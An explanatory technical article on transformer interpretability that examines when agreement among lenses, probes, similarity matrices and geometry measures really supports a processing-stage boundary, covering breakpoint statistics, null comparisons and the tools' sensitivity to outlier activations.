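# When agreement among interpretability tools is evidence for a processing boundary inside a transformer

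## What a stage boundary is and which tools report one

A transformer language model predicts the next piece of a text by passing the text through a stack of layers, a dozen in a small model and many dozens in a large one. Interpretability researchers often divide this stack into stages, with early layers combining fragments into words, middle layers computing what the words mean in context, and late layers producing a prediction. In such an account, a stage boundary is the depth at which the model switches from one kind of processing to another.

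Researchers usually support a claimed boundary by showing that several tools agree on it. Suppose a researcher applies four tools to a 32-layer model and each shows a change near layer 16. Predictions decoded from the middle of the model start to become more confident there, and a classifier trained to detect word meaning reaches its best accuracy. A heatmap of the similarity between layers shows the corner of a block, and a number describing the shape of the model's internal vectors stops rising and starts to fall. These could be four separate findings, but if all four tools take the same vectors as input, one peculiarity of those vectors could produce all four changes, which would then count as a single finding.

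The alternative to a boundary is usually gradual change. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) treat every layer as making a small correction to a running prediction, and they found that the decoded predictions tend to converge smoothly on the final one. Most researchers share the picture described in *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026), in which early layers tend to encode local, surface-level information and deeper layers progressively integrate more abstract and contextual information. This picture is compatible with either view, because "progressively" doesn't specify whether there is a boundary at any one layer.

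### The residual stream

A model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers, often several thousand long) for each. Every layer then revises these vectors in two steps. An attention block moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward block, also called an MLP, works on each position separately. Nearly all major models use the pre-norm design, which Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, set out in the form that the Llama models use. Each block receives a normalized copy of the vector, computes something from it, and adds the result to the original:

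new vector = old vector + block(normalize(old vector))

Because each block follows this rule, the vector at any depth is the token's starting vector plus the output of every block so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, a view of transformers that goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). A layer's update is what that layer adds to the stream. The distinction matters for stage claims because the stream at layer 20 still contains whatever layer 3 added, unless some layer in between added the opposite. Sun and colleagues describe this kind of cancellation for massive activations, extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few tokens, which one or two early blocks add and a few late blocks cancel.

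The normalizing step is commonly either RMSNorm or LayerNorm. RMSNorm, which Llama and Qwen models use, rescales a vector to a fixed length (the square root of its number of coordinates) without changing its direction. LayerNorm, which GPT-2 and Pythia models use, subtracts the average of the coordinates, then divides by their standard deviation. In both cases the block works on a vector of standard size. A researcher who saves the residual stream for analysis normally gets the vector before this step, with its original length. A tool may therefore respond to differences in length that normalization removes before the next block uses the vector.

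Where a boundary seems to fall can also depend on whether the measurement includes the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, which many models place in front of every text. In a decoder-only model, the type behind most chatbots, each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. Nothing comes before the BOS token, so its vector at a given layer is the same whatever text follows. Massive activations also occur most often at this token.

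Papers also differ in how they count depth. Researchers who compare models of different sizes usually give relative depth, the layer number divided by the total number of layers. A relative depth of 0.5 means layer 6 in the 12-layer GPT-2 Small and layer 24 in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL. An error of one layer is about 8 percent of the small model's depth and 2 percent of the large model's. Some papers number blocks instead of layers. Sun and colleagues count the attention and feed-forward halves of each layer as separate blocks, so the 32 layers of Llama 2 7B make 64 blocks, and block 4 is the feed-forward half of layer 2.

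### Four families of tool

A lens turns an intermediate vector into a prediction over the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the model's final normalization and output matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer, as though the remaining layers added nothing. The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues first passes the vector through a small learned transformation, one per layer, trained to bring the decoded prediction as close as possible to the model's final output. The better choice depends on the question, and *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) prefers the logit lens because it studies how close the stream is to a state from which the answer can be read directly, whereas the tuned lens compensates for processing still to come. Either lens gives a curve over depth. The curve often shows either the prediction's entropy, which is high when the prediction spreads over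 many tokens and low when it concentrates on a few, or the divergence between the decoded prediction and the final one. A boundary in such a curve is the layer where a flat stretch ends and a fall begins.

A probe is a small classifier trained to recover a property from the vectors at one layer. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) describes the common linear form, a logistic regression that converts a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates into the probability that the property is present. Researchers train a separate probe at each layer and plot accuracy against depth. They place a boundary where accuracy jumps, levels off or peaks. A peak is a weaker sign than a jump, since a curve that rises and falls slowly also has a peak.

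A similarity matrix compares every layer with every other on the same inputs and displays the scores as a square heatmap. The score can be the cosine between a token's vectors at two layers, which is 1 when they point the same way. It can also be centered kernel alignment (CKA), which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when inputs that resemble each other at one layer also do so at the other. Similar layers form a bright square along the diagonal, and the boundary is the corner where one square ends and the next begins. Some papers plot only the similarity between neighbouring layers, as a curve. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) uses such a curve as part of its case for three stages, in which early layers turn the input into abstract concepts, middle layers reason over them and late layers put the result into words. It interprets a peak in the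 curve as a run of idle, redundant layers within the reasoning stage.

Geometry measures describe the shape of the cloud that the vectors form at each layer, not what the vectors encode. Matrix entropy measures how evenly the cloud spreads over its possible directions, and intrinsic dimension estimates how many independent numbers are needed to locate a point within it. Anisotropy is the tendency of the vectors to point in similar directions. Researchers measure it by the mean cosine between pairs of vectors or by the share of the largest singular value, which shows how far a single direction dominates the cloud. Each measure gives one number per layer, and a boundary is a bend or turning point in the resulting curve.

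Locating the bends can take some statistical work. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted smooth single-humped curves to the geometry profiles of eight Qwen and OLMo models, and for most of them the fit explained at least 90 percent of the variation. A consensus procedure then placed two breakpoints on each profile, giving three phases. The breakpoints fell in consistent places across the models, which is evidence of a regular pattern. But one can divide any smooth hump into a rising side, a top and a falling side, even if nothing abrupt happens where they meet. In the same models, the rate at which the right token appeared among the top guesses changed continuously through all three phases. The study also found that deeper models have a longer middle phase while the outer two keep roughly the same number of layers, so a boundary that stays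 at the same layer number across models will shift when plotted by relative depth.

### The four-stage hypothesis

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2024) proposes four stages, each with its own observable signatures. Few other stage claims draw on as many kinds of evidence. Lad, Lee and colleagues studied five families of decoder-only models (GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5) with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, mostly on a million tokens of varied text.

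| Stage | What the layers do, on this account | Signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine neighbouring tokens into whole words and names | Severe damage when a layer is deleted or swapped with its neighbour; attention concentrated on nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Build up features of meaning from context | Rising probe accuracy; greater effect on the output when activations are patched in from another run; little progress toward the next token |
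| Prediction ensembling | Convert those features into candidate next tokens | "Prediction neurons" appear, which raise the scores of particular tokens; the decoded prediction starts to narrow |
| Residual sharpening | Remove what no longer helps the prediction | "Suppression neurons" appear, which lower the scores of particular tokens; the prediction narrows further as feed-forward outputs grow |

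Three of the four tool families contribute evidence. CKA matrices for GPT-2 XL and Pythia 2.8B show blocks along the diagonal. On Word-in-Context, a test of whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences, the linear probe's accuracy climbs through the early layers, peaks in the middle and then declines. The differences are modest, with plotted accuracies running from a little above the 50 percent expected from guessing to the low sixties. Under the logit lens, entropy stays high through the early and middle layers and starts a steady decline around the midpoint. Lad and colleagues use the probe and logit-lens results to argue that the second stage is separate from the third, because information about meaning is already present in the middle of the model but the model is not yet using it to predict.

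They write that the boundaries are approximate and that several stages may occur within a single layer. The stages also describe averages, and individual tokens may take different paths. The preprint's abstract calls the scheme a "framework", and the later conference version, by Lad, Lee and colleagues (2025), *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, calls it "a hypothesis". Papers that cite the work can omit these qualifications. For example, *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) introduces it with the statement that layers have distinct behaviours which "change sharply in depth".

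### Three claims that get confused

"The model changes at layer L" can mean that a measurement, the representation, or the computation changes there. Each meaning requires different evidence, and papers easily shift from one meaning to another.

A claim about a measurement covers only a number and the procedure that produced it, so a change in the number may imply little about the model. Belrose and colleagues give an example using a passage from a machine-learning abstract. The logit lens produced no interpretable predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21, but the tuned lens recovered sensible predictions from earlier layers of the same model on the same text. The information was already present before layer 21, where it took on a format that the output matrix could use. A reader with only the logit lens plot might wrongly conclude that the model begins to form its prediction at that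 layer.

A claim about the representation is about the vectors themselves, either what information they carry or how they are arranged. A change in the representation can be real but narrow. In Pythia 12B, Belrose and colleagues compared how the coordinates vary together at each pair of layers and found that layer 4 introduces two outlier dimensions large enough to dominate the comparison. With those two removed, the remaining thousands of coordinates change smoothly with depth. The change at layer 4 is therefore confined to two coordinates, which falls far short of a new stage of processing.

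The computation changes at layer L if the layers after it do a different kind of work from the layers before it. This is what people generally mean by a stage boundary, and it is the hardest of the three to detect from the residual stream, because the stream is a sum. Suppose the stream at some position has length 100 and the next layer adds an orthogonal update of length 5. The cosine between the vectors before and after is about 0.999, so a cosine matrix would hardly show the change even if that layer did something no earlier layer does. Conversely, one very large update will produce a visible edge in the matrix even if the kind of work stays the same.

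Lad and colleagues infer from the CKA blocks that adjacent layers share a "computation motif". They may, but adjacent layers also share nearly all the terms of the running sum, and that alone would make their representations similar. The paper also reports where attention goes and which tokens a neuron's output weights promote or suppress. These signatures bear on computation more directly because they concern what the layers do rather than what has accumulated in the stream, but some mark a boundary more clearly than others. Attention to nearby tokens fades gradually with depth. Prediction neurons begin to appear around the midpoint and become denser through the later layers. Only the suppression neurons rise sharply, close to the end of the network.

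## Deciding whether the tools agree on a layer

Before researchers can say that several tools agree on layer 16, they need a rule for turning each tool's curve or heatmap into a layer number. The choice of rule matters because many rules return a boundary whatever the data look like, and some tend to put it at the same depth in every model.

### From a curve or heatmap to a layer

The simplest rule places the boundary at the largest difference in value between adjacent layers. Every curve has a largest difference, so this rule always finds a boundary. *When Shallow Wins* (2026) uses a looser rule that flags several layers. It averages the length of the vectors at each layer, takes the absolute change from layer to layer, and counts every change at or above the 75th percentile as a transition. About a quarter of the layers always meet this threshold, so a 32-layer model gets about eight transitions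 even if its vectors grow almost evenly.

A second rule fits straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. Muggeo (2008), in *segmented*, a guide to a widely available program for such fits, uses a form equivalent to this one:

value = a + β₁ · layer + β₂ · max(0, layer − ψ)

Here ψ is the breakpoint, β₁ is the slope before it and β₂ is the change in slope after it. The program searches for the ψ that minimizes the squared error. The researcher decides how many breakpoints to allow, often by eye. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) fitted three segments to curves over training time because the curves seemed to stagnate, then rise abruptly, then level off.

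For a similarity matrix, Goel, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Surfing the Activation Wave*, score the step between two neighbouring layers by how much their rows differ:

δ(ℓ) = ‖M(ℓ+1, ·) − M(ℓ, ·)‖

M(i, j) is the CKA between layers i and j, and the bars denote the length of the difference vector. For example, a four-layer model might have two blocks, layers 1–2 and layers 3–4, with CKA 1 within each block and 0.5 between them. The score would be 0 within each block and 1 from layer 2 to layer 3. Goel and colleagues treat large peaks in the score as boundaries. They found several in Qwen3-4B, with two large blocks in the middle of the model. Llama-3.1-8B looked much the same throughout, apart from its first and last layers, so this tool would give little support to a mid-depth boundary there.

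Some rules for locating boundaries partly fix where they fall in advance. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) places boundaries at the low points between peaks in a curve, but the ends of the model fix the first and last. The chord method in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* looks for one break in each half of the profile, and its estimates still move by one to three layers depending on the resolution setting. Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, report three phases with consistent boundaries in three models, but they define those boundaries as one quarter and three quarters of the depth, so any set of models would agree.

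### Why a smooth curve still gets a breakpoint

If a tool's measurements follow a parabola when plotted against depth, their slope changes at the same rate everywhere, so no layer is special. Yet the best-fitting broken line bends exactly halfway through the model and removes about 94 percent of the squared error that a single straight line leaves. A bend at 40 percent of the depth removes nearly as much, 90 percent. A researcher who looked only at the improvement in fit would report a strong boundary in the middle of the model.

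Fits that look for a jump in the average level have a similar weakness. In the simulations in *Wild binary segmentation for multiple change-point detection* (2014), false change-points on a steady slope tended to fall toward its middle, and in some cases also near its edges. A related problem occurs in series that accumulate random shocks. *Spurious Break* (Nunes, Kuan and Newbold, 1995) showed that a fit can place a break near the middle of such a series when it has none, and *A Note on Spurious Break* (Bai, 1998) proved this mathematically. The residual stream is also a running sum, but the proof doesn't carry over directly because the terms are learned updates and a model has only a few dozen layers. Still, one would expect a fit to gradual drift to put its break near mid-depth, so boundaries found there deserve extra suspicion.

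Two methods can agree exactly on breaks that a third does not find. *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026) tracked the mix of topics in Reddit discussions of education month by month. Two of its methods must be given the number of breaks to return. For each number from one to five, they chose the same months. A third method, which adds a break only when the improvement in fit outweighs a penalty, found none at any penalty tried. The paper interprets this as gradual drift, though its main analysis keeps two of the breaks.

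### Testing for a break and giving an interval

An ordinary significance test on the change in slope is misleading because the researcher has searched for the breakpoint that best fits the data. Muggeo warns that such tests produce false positives three to five times as often as they should. The Davies test accounts for the search by computing the test statistic at several candidate breakpoints, usually five to ten, taking the largest, and correcting the p-value for how much the statistic varies between candidates. According to R Documentation's *davies.test {segmented}*, the version for ordinary linear models works even for small samples, which is useful when the sample is 32 layers.

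The threshold can instead be set by simulation. For a jump in the average, *Detecting A Single Change-point* (Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz, 2022) generates many series of pure noise, records the largest statistic over all positions in each, and sets the threshold from those maxima. False positives in independent noise cluster near the two ends of the series, so excluding very short segments makes the test more accurate, if the researcher has grounds for a minimum length. The paper also shows that estimates of a detected jump's size tend to be too high, by 62 percent on average when the test could detect a real jump only about half the time.

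The researcher should check whether the broken line fits clearly better than a smooth curve, such as a quadratic. Comparing it only with a straight line is too weak a test, because a broken line would easily win that comparison on the parabola too. Researchers often compare models with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which balances fit against the number of parameters, and Muggeo suggests it for choosing the number of breaks. But Nunes, Newbold and Kuan (1996), in *Spurious number of breaks*, showed that it selects too many breaks in series that accumulate shocks. A safer check is to simulate curves from the fitted smooth model, with errors as large and as correlated between neighbouring layers as the real ones, and count how often adding a breakpoint improves the fit as much as it does in the real data.

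The estimated boundary also needs a confidence interval. One way to get one is to resample the prompts with replacement, recompute the curve, and refit the breakpoint, perhaps a thousand times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the resulting layers. *CAST* (2025) used this kind of resampling to put bands around its layer-wise curves, with 2,000 text sequences but only 20 resamples, too few to estimate the ends of a 95 percent interval well.

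Varying only the prompts leaves out the uncertainty from the analysis settings. *HalluSAE* (2026), a study of detecting false statements by language models, places the start of a transition zone at layer 23.0 ± 0.1 in one stability analysis and at 23.6 ± 0.9 across different parameter settings. A narrow interval also doesn't show that a break exists, because with enough prompts, a breakpoint fitted to a smooth parabola would have a very narrow interval too.

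### How often tools agree by chance

Suppose four tools each give one boundary in a 32-layer model. The researcher has to decide, preferably before looking at the results, how close counts as agreement. Two layers either way is a reasonable tolerance, given how far breakpoints move with the settings. If the first tool gives layer 16, the window runs from layer 14 to layer 18. A tool that placed its boundary at random would land in those five layers with probability 5/32, or about 0.16. If the other three tools all placed their boundaries at random and independently, all three would land there with probability (5/32)³, or about 0.004.

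That calculation assumes that every layer is equally likely, so it may overstate the evidence against chance. If each tool tends to place its break somewhere in the same ten middle layers, as may happen when the tools fit a break to gradual drift, the probability that one further tool agrees by chance rises to 5/10, and the probability that all three do rises to 0.125. Chance agreement is also more likely in shallow models and with tools that report several boundaries.

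| Where each further tool places its boundaries | One tool lands within two layers | All three do |
|---|---|---|
| One boundary, anywhere in 32 layers | 0.16 | 0.004 |
| One boundary, within the same ten middle layers | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| One boundary, anywhere in 12 layers | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Three boundaries, anywhere in 32 layers | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| Eight boundaries, anywhere in 32 layers | 0.79 | 0.49 |

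These figures assume that the whole window fits inside the available layers, that the tools are independent, and that the researcher reports every tool. Tools that read the same vectors usually are not independent. If a researcher tries nine further tools, each placing one boundary at random in 32 layers, the chance that at least three match the first is about 0.15. If the researcher reports only those three, the agreement will appear to have had a 0.004 chance of happening at random.

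Measuring where tools usually place their boundaries is better than guessing. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) addressed a similar problem when testing whether the same attention heads (the separate units within an attention block) matter for flattering users and for lying. The two sets of heads could overlap merely because important heads cluster in certain layers. The study therefore shuffled the heads only within each layer, which preserves the clustering, and the overlap still exceeded chance in all eight models tested.

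For stage boundaries, a researcher could compare the lens boundary in one model with the probe boundary in another, using relative depth. If these mismatched pairs agree as often as pairs from the same model, the agreement isn't evidence of anything specific to either model. It might come from biases in the tools, or from a real boundary that all the models share.

### Null comparisons

A null comparison repeats the whole procedure, from vectors to boundary, after removing something the claim depends on. A sound boundary should disappear in this comparison but remain when the prompts or the training seed (the random starting point of a training run) are changed.

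| Comparison | Result that favours the boundary | What that result rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network of the same architecture | Boundary disappears | The architecture, the input tokens or the detection rule produces it without training | Anything learned in training, including artifacts |
| Shuffled layers | Boundary disappears | Any set of values would give it, in whatever order | Smooth drift, which shuffling also destroys |
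| Shuffled labels | Probe accuracy falls to chance | The probe is fitting noise | The property was already readable from the tokens |
| Other prompts | Boundary stays | It depends on particular texts | Artifacts that occur on all texts |
| Other training seeds | Boundary stays | It is an accident of one training run | Artifacts that training produces every time |

Testing an untrained network can show that a pattern that looks meaningful comes from the architecture. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) plotted every coordinate of the internal vectors across layers and found a banded diamond lattice that widened with depth. Randomly initialized language, vision and audio models had the lattice too, and training only skewed it.

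*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes a general case for this comparison. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard analysis found brain regions that responded, because it didn't correct for the number of regions tested. Interpretability has similar cases, and a probe on a randomly initialized BERT can predict the sentiment of film reviews better than guessing. The proposed remedy is to run the same method on many randomized copies of the network and compute

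p = (1 + number of randomized copies that score at least as high as the trained model) / (number of copies + 1)

With 100 copies, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01.

The paper applied this test to three probing tasks. Probes on every layer of trained BERT classified film-review sentiment far better than chance, but no layer differed significantly from the randomized copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers differed significantly. The other layers may still carry that information, since much of it is readable from the token vectors before any layer has run. The third task was predicting the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160m, using randomized copies that kept the trained token vectors. Those vectors alone explained about 45 percent of the variation in location. Random layers lowered this to about 38 percent by the last layer, while trained layers raised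 it slightly. A curve can therefore slope with depth even when the layers have learned nothing, so evidence for a boundary has to be a change beyond that slope.

A researcher who searches all layers of the trained model for the largest break must also search all layers of each untrained copy. Comparing the trained model's best layer with the same layer in the copies would overstate the result. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) follows this principle when it looks for the best-matching layers of two models, recomputing the maximum over layers after every shuffle of the inputs.

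Even a clear difference between a trained and an untrained network doesn't rule out artifacts of training, because the untrained network lacks them. Pandey and colleagues found that the cosine between neighbouring layers stayed above 0.92 throughout an untrained network, while in trained GPT-2 it rose from 0.35–0.55 in the early layers to 0.70–0.85 in the middle. (The caption of another figure in the paper describes its data as mock data, so the numbers need checking.) They conclude that the phases come from "trained computation". The comparison supports the claim that the phases come from training, but it doesn't establish that they reflect computation, since training also produces massive activations and outlier coordinates.

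Comparing a trained model with untrained copies could mislead in Pythia 12B, where Belrose and colleagues found two outlier dimensions at layer 4. If 100 untrained copies lacked these outliers, a boundary at layer 4 could get the smallest possible p-value even though the two dimensions caused it. Partly trained checkpoints, which the dead salmon paper also suggests as a comparison, can help. A boundary that appears in training well before the outliers cannot come from them, but one that appears at the same time might.

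## Working out what each tool can and cannot detect

Outliers like the two dimensions at layer 4 of Pythia 12B change the results of some tools and not others, and a tool's formula usually shows whether its result will change. A tool is invariant to a transformation if applying that transformation to the vectors never changes the tool's result. If a tool is invariant to doubling the length of every vector, such a doubling cannot cause a boundary in its curve. A researcher who knows each tool's invariances can predict which tools an artifact should affect, then compare the prediction with the data.

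In the formulas below, h is one token's residual vector at one layer, and X is a matrix with one such vector per row.

### Lenses and cosine similarity

The logit lens, in the form that *TriLens* (2026) uses for current RMSNorm models, is

prediction = softmax(W · norm(h))

Here norm is the model's final normalization, and W is its output matrix, which gives each vocabulary item a score called a logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Because norm brings every vector to a standard size, multiplying a token's vector by any positive number doesn't change its prediction, even if the number differs between tokens. Rotating the vectors or adding something to them does change the predictions, because W stays fixed.

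The tuned lens first applies a learned matrix A and a learned shift b:

prediction = softmax(W · norm(A · h + b))

A trained tuned lens does respond to the length of h, because b stays the same size when h grows. But Belrose and colleagues train a separate A and b for each layer, and in principle these can undo any invertible linear change to that layer's vectors, plus any constant shift. With only 250 training steps, A and b may not undo such changes completely.

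Cosine similarity divides the dot product of two vectors by their lengths:

cos(h, h′) = (h · h′) / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖)

Like the logit lens, cosine similarity does not change when each vector is rescaled separately, but it is very sensitive to adding the same vector to both. For example, two perpendicular vectors of length 1 have a cosine of 0. Adding the same vector of length 10, perpendicular to both, to each of them raises their cosine to 0.99.

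Some researchers remove shared shifts by subtracting the average vector before computing cosine similarity, as *Tracing Representation Progression* (Jiang, Zhou and Zhu, 2024) does when comparing layers. The measure then no longer ignores the length of each token's vector, because lengthening one vector changes both the average and that token's direction from it. Two papers that both report "cosine similarity" may therefore be using measures that miss different changes.

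### CKA, matrix entropy and intrinsic dimension

CKA compares X with a matrix Y, which holds the vectors of the same tokens at another layer. After subtracting the average of each column, the linear version is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Rotating all of a layer's vectors together, adding the same vector to all of them, or multiplying them all by the same number makes no difference. Lengthening some tokens more than others does, and so does stretching some coordinates more than others, as *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) proves.

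Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues chose this sensitivity deliberately in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). They found that separately trained image networks develop similar high-variance directions, and argued that a similarity score should give those directions more weight. In a language model, however, the highest-variance directions may be outliers, so *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) drops the five coordinates with the highest variance before computing CKA.

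Cosine and CKA can disagree because of these differences. If one layer only rotated the previous layer's vectors, cosine would fall while CKA stayed at 1. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) uses this contrast to interpret its results. In a study of code in several programming languages, *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) found that the ratio of text lengths had a correlation of 0.85 with cosine similarity and −0.35 with CKA. The cosine scores used averaged vectors and the CKA scores used all the tokens, so the averaging may explain part of the difference.

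Matrix entropy, as Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, define it, starts from the eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … of XXᵀ. Each eigenvalue is the amount of squared length that lies along one principal direction of the cloud. In the version they mostly use,

entropy = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, where pⱼ = λⱼ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)

Rotation doesn't change the eigenvalues, and overall scaling cancels in the division. Lengthening a single token's vector changes the entropy, as it does CKA. Unlike CKA, entropy also changes when the same vector is added to every token, because this formula doesn't subtract the average first.

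A common estimator of intrinsic dimension, TwoNN, uses only the distances from each token to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, r₁ and r₂. Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, showed that if the points have roughly even density locally, the fraction of points with a ratio r₂/r₁ of at most μ is

F(μ) = 1 − μ^(−d)

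where d is the dimension. Plotting −log(1 − F) against log μ should then give a straight line through the origin with slope d. Rotation, a shared shift and overall scaling all leave the ratios unchanged, and Hadfield (2026), in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks*, lists these as invariances that any sensible estimator of dimension should have.

A lone distant token hardly affects TwoNN. It isn't among the nearest neighbours of any other token, and its own two nearest neighbours are almost equally far away, so its ratio is close to 1 and its point on the plot lies near the origin. Large differences in length across many tokens affect the estimate more. For 2,500 points in 20 dimensions with heavy-tailed lengths, Facco and colleagues estimated a dimension of 6.05, and 22.16 after discarding the 10 percent of points with the largest ratios. Repeated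 BOS tokens have identical vectors, so r₁ is zero and the ratio is undefined unless the researcher removes the duplicates.

### Linear probes

A linear probe for a yes-or-no property computes

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + c)))

and training chooses the weights w and the constant c. If an invertible linear map and a shift change all the vectors, some other w and c give exactly the same predictions. A retrained probe should then be as accurate as before, provided that training finds the best fit and puts no penalty on the weights.

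Most probes do have a penalty, usually an L2 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the squared weights and discourages overfitting. If every vector becomes ten times longer, weights one tenth the size give the same predictions, and their penalty is one hundredth as large. The penalty therefore weakens as the vectors grow from layer to layer. Accuracy may rise if the penalty was too strong in the early layers, or fall if probes on the later layers overfit, even though the vectors contain the same information.

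Standardizing the vectors prevents this. For each layer, the researcher subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation. According to *Cosine Misleads* (2026), probe accuracy without this step reflects the scale of the vectors more than the information in them. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) reports that most earlier work trained probes on raw vectors, so many published accuracy curves may partly reflect vector scale.

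Another check is to vary the penalty. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found a jump in probe accuracy between layers 8 and 9 of TabPFNv2, a transformer for tables of data. When the probes were retrained with five penalty strengths spanning a 10,000-fold range, the jump was between 0.29 and 0.32 every time. Changing the penalty 10,000-fold is equivalent to changing the length of the vectors a hundredfold, so a difference in overall length is unlikely to explain the jump.

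Removing the penalty is rarely practical. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) trained its probes on a dataset of 600 prompts, with 2,560 coordinates per vector. With so many more coordinates than examples, an unpenalized probe can usually fit any labels perfectly. Many solutions then fit equally well, and Kornblith and colleagues note that the scale of the input affects which one training reaches. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) adds that unpenalized probes tend to find directions that are less faithful when researchers intervene on them.

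### Predicting which tools an artifact moves

The table applies these invariances to three disturbances, each appearing suddenly at one layer while everything else stays the same. The second, a huge dimension, has two versions because its effect depends on whether the dimension's value varies between tokens. "Hardly" means the disturbance affects one token out of many in an average or a fit. The probe rows assume that the training examples don't include the huge token.

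| Tool | One huge token | One huge dimension, constant across tokens | One huge dimension, varying across tokens | All vectors longer by the same factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens, averaged over tokens | Hardly | Moves | Moves | No change |
| Tuned lens, retrained at each layer | Hardly | Mostly absorbed | Mostly absorbed | Mostly absorbed |
| Cosine between layers, averaged over tokens | Hardly | Moves | Moves | No change |
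| Linear CKA | Moves | No change | Moves | No change |
| Matrix entropy | Moves | Moves | Moves | No change |
| Intrinsic dimension (TwoNN) | Hardly | No change | Moves if large enough | No change |
| Probe with L2 penalty, raw vectors | No change | No change | May move | May move |
| Probe with L2 penalty, standardized vectors | No change | No change | No change | No change |

The two measures of anisotropy also respond differently to a single token whose vector has a very large norm. Such a token can account for most of the squared length in X, which raises the share of the largest singular value. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) proves that this also forces matrix entropy down. The mean cosine hardly changes, because among 100 tokens only 2 percent of the pairs include the large one.

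If CKA and matrix entropy both show a boundary at layer 16 but the logit lens and intrinsic dimension don't, the pattern matches what one huge token would produce. If the logit lens, cosine and entropy change but CKA and intrinsic dimension don't, a huge constant dimension is a better candidate explanation. If a standardized probe changes along with all the others, none of these disturbances is enough to explain the agreement by itself. Matching one of these patterns doesn't prove that the boundary is an artifact, since a real change in processing could also affect only some of the tools.

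The table covers only the direct effect of each disturbance, but several may occur together. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that a huge BOS vector tends to appear at the same layers as attention sinks, where many heads put most of their attention on the BOS token. The sinks affect what the other tokens receive, so the readings of tools that hardly respond to the huge vector itself might still change.

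Averaging the vectors in each prompt can also change which column of the table an artifact belongs in. Skean and colleagues do this for one version of matrix entropy, which compares prompts instead of tokens. If the prompts have equal length, the BOS token adds the same large vector to every average, so it acts like a huge constant dimension and changes entropy but not CKA. If the prompts differ in length, averaging dilutes the BOS vector by different amounts, and CKA may change too.

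Cosine similarity between averaged prompt activations can become almost meaningless. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found values of about 1.000 for essentially any pair of words, including random pairs, because of a single early token, so it excluded the first token from its averages.

### How one large coordinate flattens a lens prediction

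A huge dimension shrinks the other coordinates used by the logit lens, because RMSNorm scales the whole vector to a fixed length. Suppose a vector's ordinary coordinates have a combined length of 10, and one additional coordinate has a value of 99.5. The vector's length is then about 100, and the additional coordinate carries 99 percent of the squared length. After RMSNorm, the ordinary coordinates are ten times smaller than they would be without this outlier. In general, an outlier that carries a fraction f of the squared length multiplies the other normalized coordinates by √(1 − f).

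If the outlier has no direct effect on the logits, the difference between any two logits also shrinks tenfold. Suppose only two next tokens are plausible and their logits differ by 5. Without the outlier, the likelier token gets a probability of 99.3 percent. With it, the difference is 0.5 and the probability is 62 percent. The ranking stays the same, but the entropy of the prediction rises from 0.06 bits to 0.96 bits, close to the maximum of 1 bit for two options. If a later layer removed the outlier, lens entropy would fall suddenly, and a researcher might take that layer for the start of a prediction stage.

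Normalization also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports gains as low as 0.006 on outlier dimensions, compared with an average of about 1. A gain this small almost removes the outlier's own contribution to the logits, but it doesn't restore the other coordinates, because it is applied after they have shrunk. With an ordinary gain, the outlier also raises the logits of particular tokens wherever it occurs, which could sharpen the prediction instead of flattening it. The largest coordinate isn't necessarily the only one with a reduced gain. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) reports that, in a model with 51 million parameters, the gain on the largest coordinate was comparable to the gains on other large ones.

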